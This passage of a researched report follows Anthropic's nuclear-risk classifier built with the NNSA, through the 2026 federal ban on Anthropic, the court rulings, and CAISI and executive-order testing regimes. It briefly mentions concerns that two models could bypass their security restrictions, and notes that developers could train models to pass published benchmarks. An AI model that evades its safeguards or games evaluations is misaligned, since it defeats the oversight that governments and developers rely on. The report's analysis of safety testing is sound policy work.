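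Stephenson's organization, the Federation of American Scientists, later made a broader proposal to bring more people into such work through regular channels between government, developers, the national laboratories and outside experts. Of these groups, only outside experts are missing from Anthropic's account of the classifier. The federation's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), followed a meeting that February of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants described a problem of translation between officials, who often do not understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers, who often do not understand nuclear operations. The meeting was mostly about AI in military nuclear systems, but the NNSA's list is a good example of the translation they wanted.

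Anthropic replied in WIRED that much of its safety work, including the classifier, aims to prepare for future risks. This reasonably answers Khlaaf's point that today's Claude may contain no secret information. The classifier took months of work with a government agency, and it would be reckless to start only after a model had begun giving useful help with weapons.

The reply is weaker as a defence of this classifier. The NNSA based its indicators on tests of the models available in 2024 and early 2025, and future misuse may look different. For example, a classifier built around questions and answers might label the use of AI with open-source physics codes as ordinary programming. Preparing for future misuse would therefore mean repeating the red teaming and updating the indicators as models improve, which Anthropic cannot do properly without the NNSA.

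### Whether other developers adopted it

Anthropic wanted the project to be a model for the rest of the industry. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the short announcement that accompanied its detailed post, the company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

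No other developer appears to have said publicly that it has adopted the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum linked to Anthropic's work in its January 2026 update, but only as an example of a possible safeguard, alongside removing certain information from models and limiting what is publicly available about nuclear sites. The Forum did not name any company that had adopted the classifier, and wrote that it was still substantially uncertain which further measures were needed and who should take them.

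Other companies also consider nuclear risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for instance, lists nuclear information among the dangers that the company's safety framework covers. This shows that Google is looking for nuclear risk, but not that it uses Anthropic's method.

A member company of the Frontier Model Forum could also have received the indicators and built its own classifier without announcing it. According to *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the page for the Forum's programme on the subject, the Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could be dangerous. The company would probably have needed the NNSA's help to check the results, and a classifier on its servers could not monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

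## The 2026 federal ban on Anthropic and the testing that followed

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the department as part of the programme. It listed the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore among its past projects with the department. Claude was still available across Livermore the following February, so "past" does not necessarily mean that the projects had ended.

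The new partnership was for research rather than testing. Anthropic wanted to give the department's scientists access to Claude and to a team of its engineers, who would build AI agents (models that take actions) and connect Claude to scientific instruments. The work would cover energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. Anthropic wrote that it could affect all 17 national laboratories, which include Sandia, but described the plans tentatively, saying that it "seeks to provide" access and calling future arrangements "potential". It announced no further red teaming with the NNSA.

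### The order of 27 February 2026

The partnership had barely begun when Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon, which had awarded it a deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, citing the Washington Post, that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. That question is unrelated to the NNSA's tests.

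On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, though his post also allowed a six-month phase-out. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) describes the phase-out as a concession to military users, but Energy Department officials took it to cover their department too. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that the General Services Administration, which negotiates government-wide contracts, ended the agreement that had made Claude widely available to agencies.

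The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. The government formalized the label in March under two laws.

Hegseth's words could have applied to the weapons laboratories, because contractors run them. Sandia's contractor belongs to Honeywell, a large military supplier, so taken literally, his words would have barred Sandia from dealing with Anthropic even on NNSA business. Buntz reported in early March that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. Some organizations were freezing new uses of it or separating their accounts by contract while they waited for an answer.

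### What happened to the NNSA's tests

The NNSA does not appear to have announced whether it stopped testing Claude. In early March a spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". In the reply Salem quotes, the spokesperson did not mention the tests or the classifier. The department does not seem to have published the review's outcome.

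Trump's order, read literally, covered the tests, since a specialist who questions Claude is using Anthropic's technology. The NNSA might have argued that checking a model for danger is different from relying on it, and that a government worried about Anthropic had more reason to check its models. It might also have kept testing during the phase-out period, or paused until a court blocked the order in late March. All of these possibilities fit the public record. A complete stop through the summer seems less likely, because by then the department was openly using Claude for office work, but the NNSA may have been more cautious with a classified programme.

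The order did not force Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which the company runs on its own systems. But it may have delayed the updates Anthropic needs from the NNSA, and the company released stronger models during the dispute. A delay of a few weeks would have mattered little, but after a year Anthropic could have been watching for kinds of misuse that the NNSA had found in much weaker models.

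The NNSA's wider work on AI did not depend on Anthropic. The agency could test another developer's model, and it needed no company's cooperation to test one that anyone can download.

The ban did not prevent other parts of the government from holding technical talks with Anthropic about dangerous capabilities in its models. In June the administration used export controls to restrict two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over concerns that they could bypass their security restrictions. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, the two sides agreed on guardrails within weeks and the government lifted the controls. FedScoop does not report that the talks covered nuclear misuse or involved the NNSA.

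### Claude at the national laboratories

There is more evidence about everyday use. When Trump gave his order, Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff. In an interview that July for FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*, Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said "everybody wants" Claude. She also said the department had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024. The department's inventory of AI uses listed coding pilots at Livermore, Idaho and Pacific Northwest, and headquarters used Claude to draft documents and search for information.

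The department may have interrupted some of this use in the spring. Bridget Carper Arnone, one of Zimmer's deputies, said at a conference, apparently in March, that Joulix, the department's set of AI tools, was "only using Gemini", Google's model. FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills* reports that she said the ban had prompted the department to look for other suppliers. By July, Joulix offered both Claude and Gemini. Officials could have removed Claude after the order and restored it after the injunction, but Arnone may have been simplifying, or Joulix may not have included Claude before.

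None of these reports lists Sandia as a user of Claude. Sandia's employees had their own private version of ChatGPT, so the ban probably disrupted daily work less there than at Livermore. This is weak evidence about the nuclear tests, which needed only a few specialists and a secure computer, and which the department might not list in a public inventory.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one of the supply chain labels. AP (2026) reported in April that the administration had told the court it was taking steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. On 27 August, six months after Trump's order, Lin made her decision permanent, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing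 it.

Lin entered judgment in favor of agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic or only interim steps, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Energy Department may have been one of them if it did no more than review its contracts.

In the other court, the D.C. Circuit, two of the three judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided 25 September 2026). The exclusion applies to the Pentagon's own contracts. The Act requires the head of an agency to make a written determination before excluding a supplier, so the Energy Department would presumably need its own.

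| Measure | Aimed at | Position by November 2026 | Effect on the Energy Department's laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Judge Lin has permanently blocked it | None while her ruling stands |
| First Pentagon label (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Military contractors | Judge Lin has struck it down | None while her ruling stands |
| Second Pentagon label (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act) | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | The D.C. Circuit has upheld it; Anthropic is contesting the ruling | Possible on work for the Pentagon |

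The last of these measures could still affect laboratories that do work for the Pentagon. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer says so in writing. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. The challenge was still open in mid-November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) described the case.

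The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also worry companies that build nuclear safeguards with the NNSA. The judges accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions could be a supply chain risk because they had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. They gave Claude's inability to help make nuclear or radiological weapons as an example of a built-in restriction. Nobody appears to have argued that this restriction was the problem, and the court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. A developer could reasonably conclude that nuclear safeguards are safe to build, but it might want the NNSA to confirm this in writing.

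Administration officials have taken different positions on Anthropic. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports. Lutnick's view may matter more for AI testing, since his department houses CAISI, the centre that runs the government's voluntary tests with developers.

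### Tests through CAISI

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for tests in classified settings, with experts from the TRAINS Taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024.

Sandia belongs to the taskforce, so its specialists could be testing Google's or xAI's models for nuclear risk under these agreements, but membership alone does not show that they are.

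A month after the agreements, Trump replaced the memorandum that had put the NNSA in charge of testing AI for nuclear risk, so it is now less clear who leads this testing. Any serious test would still need the NNSA's cleared experts.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409, also issued in June 2026, created another classified process, but it apparently doesn't cover nuclear risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials builds secret benchmarks of a model's cyber capabilities. If a model reaches the threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency has authority to set the standards and decide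 which models meet them.

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's paper, objects to giving one official both jobs because nobody with the necessary expertise could then catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the government make the final decision. These centres depend on their government sponsors rather than on AI companies, so they have no stake in how the government classifies a model. Sandia is one of these centres, but the ones Liu names, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already work for the Defense Department on cybersecurity.

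A similar objection would apply to the NNSA's work with Anthropic, where the agency both wrote the indicators and checked the classifier's labels. An outside laboratory could have written its own test questions without seeing the NNSA's examples. But few people outside the NNSA and its laboratories have both the clearance and the knowledge to assess nuclear weapons risks, so Sandia or Livermore might be about as independent an assessor as the government could find.

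The other criticism is about secrecy. The White House finalized its framework for testing models under the order by early August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the White House had not answered repeated requests for comment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the administration to release it. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government have to publish results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

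The White House gave CBS no reason for keeping the framework secret. The government has good reasons to hide the benchmarks, since attackers could learn from a published test what the government fears, and developers could train their models to pass it. But those reasons do not explain why the general rules for companies have to be secret too. Publishing the rules would show, among other things, whether officials had added nuclear risk to the cyber tests.

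### The NNSA's classified cloud

The NNSA has meanwhile acquired a computing system that could be useful for testing models. On 30 June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services, that will connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. It is the first cloud authorized across the NNSA's whole enterprise to process such data. The listed uses are product development and digital engineering, computing and simulation, data analysis, and the NNSA's part of the Genesis Mission. Testing AI companies' models for nuclear risk is not listed.

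The cloud would suit such tests and could supply some of the infrastructure for rapid evaluation that the NNSA lacked in late 2025. Specialists at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore could use it to question the same copy of a model and compare notes without travelling. The NNSA would still need the developer's agreement to install a proprietary model there. Some tests may also need a higher classification level, since Anthropic said the 2024 pilot took place in a top-secret environment.

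If no cloud had this authorization before June 2026, the testers in the 2024 pilot either worked under a narrower approval or kept restricted data out of the system that ran Claude. They could have kept it out by asking unclassified questions and judging the answers from memory. That would have shown whether Claude's answers contained anything dangerous, but not what it could do when given secret material.

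Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, spoke about AI at an Amazon conference on the day of the announcement. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he called it a "real challenge" for an agency that had led the world's demand for supercomputers for 30 years. Industry now invests far more in AI than the government does, and Williams said the agency could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. He was talking about using AI, but the argument is even stronger for testing it, because a developer may replace a model before a year-long test of it is finished.

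### A formal role for the laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would give the Energy Department's laboratories a part in setting hazard levels for AI models. For nuclear risk, they would help decide how much help a model may give before its developer has to act, a limit that Anthropic and the NNSA have never explained in public. The three weapons laboratories would be obvious candidates for this work. Sandia's engineers, for example, could help judge whether a model's advice would let someone turn a design into a working weapon.
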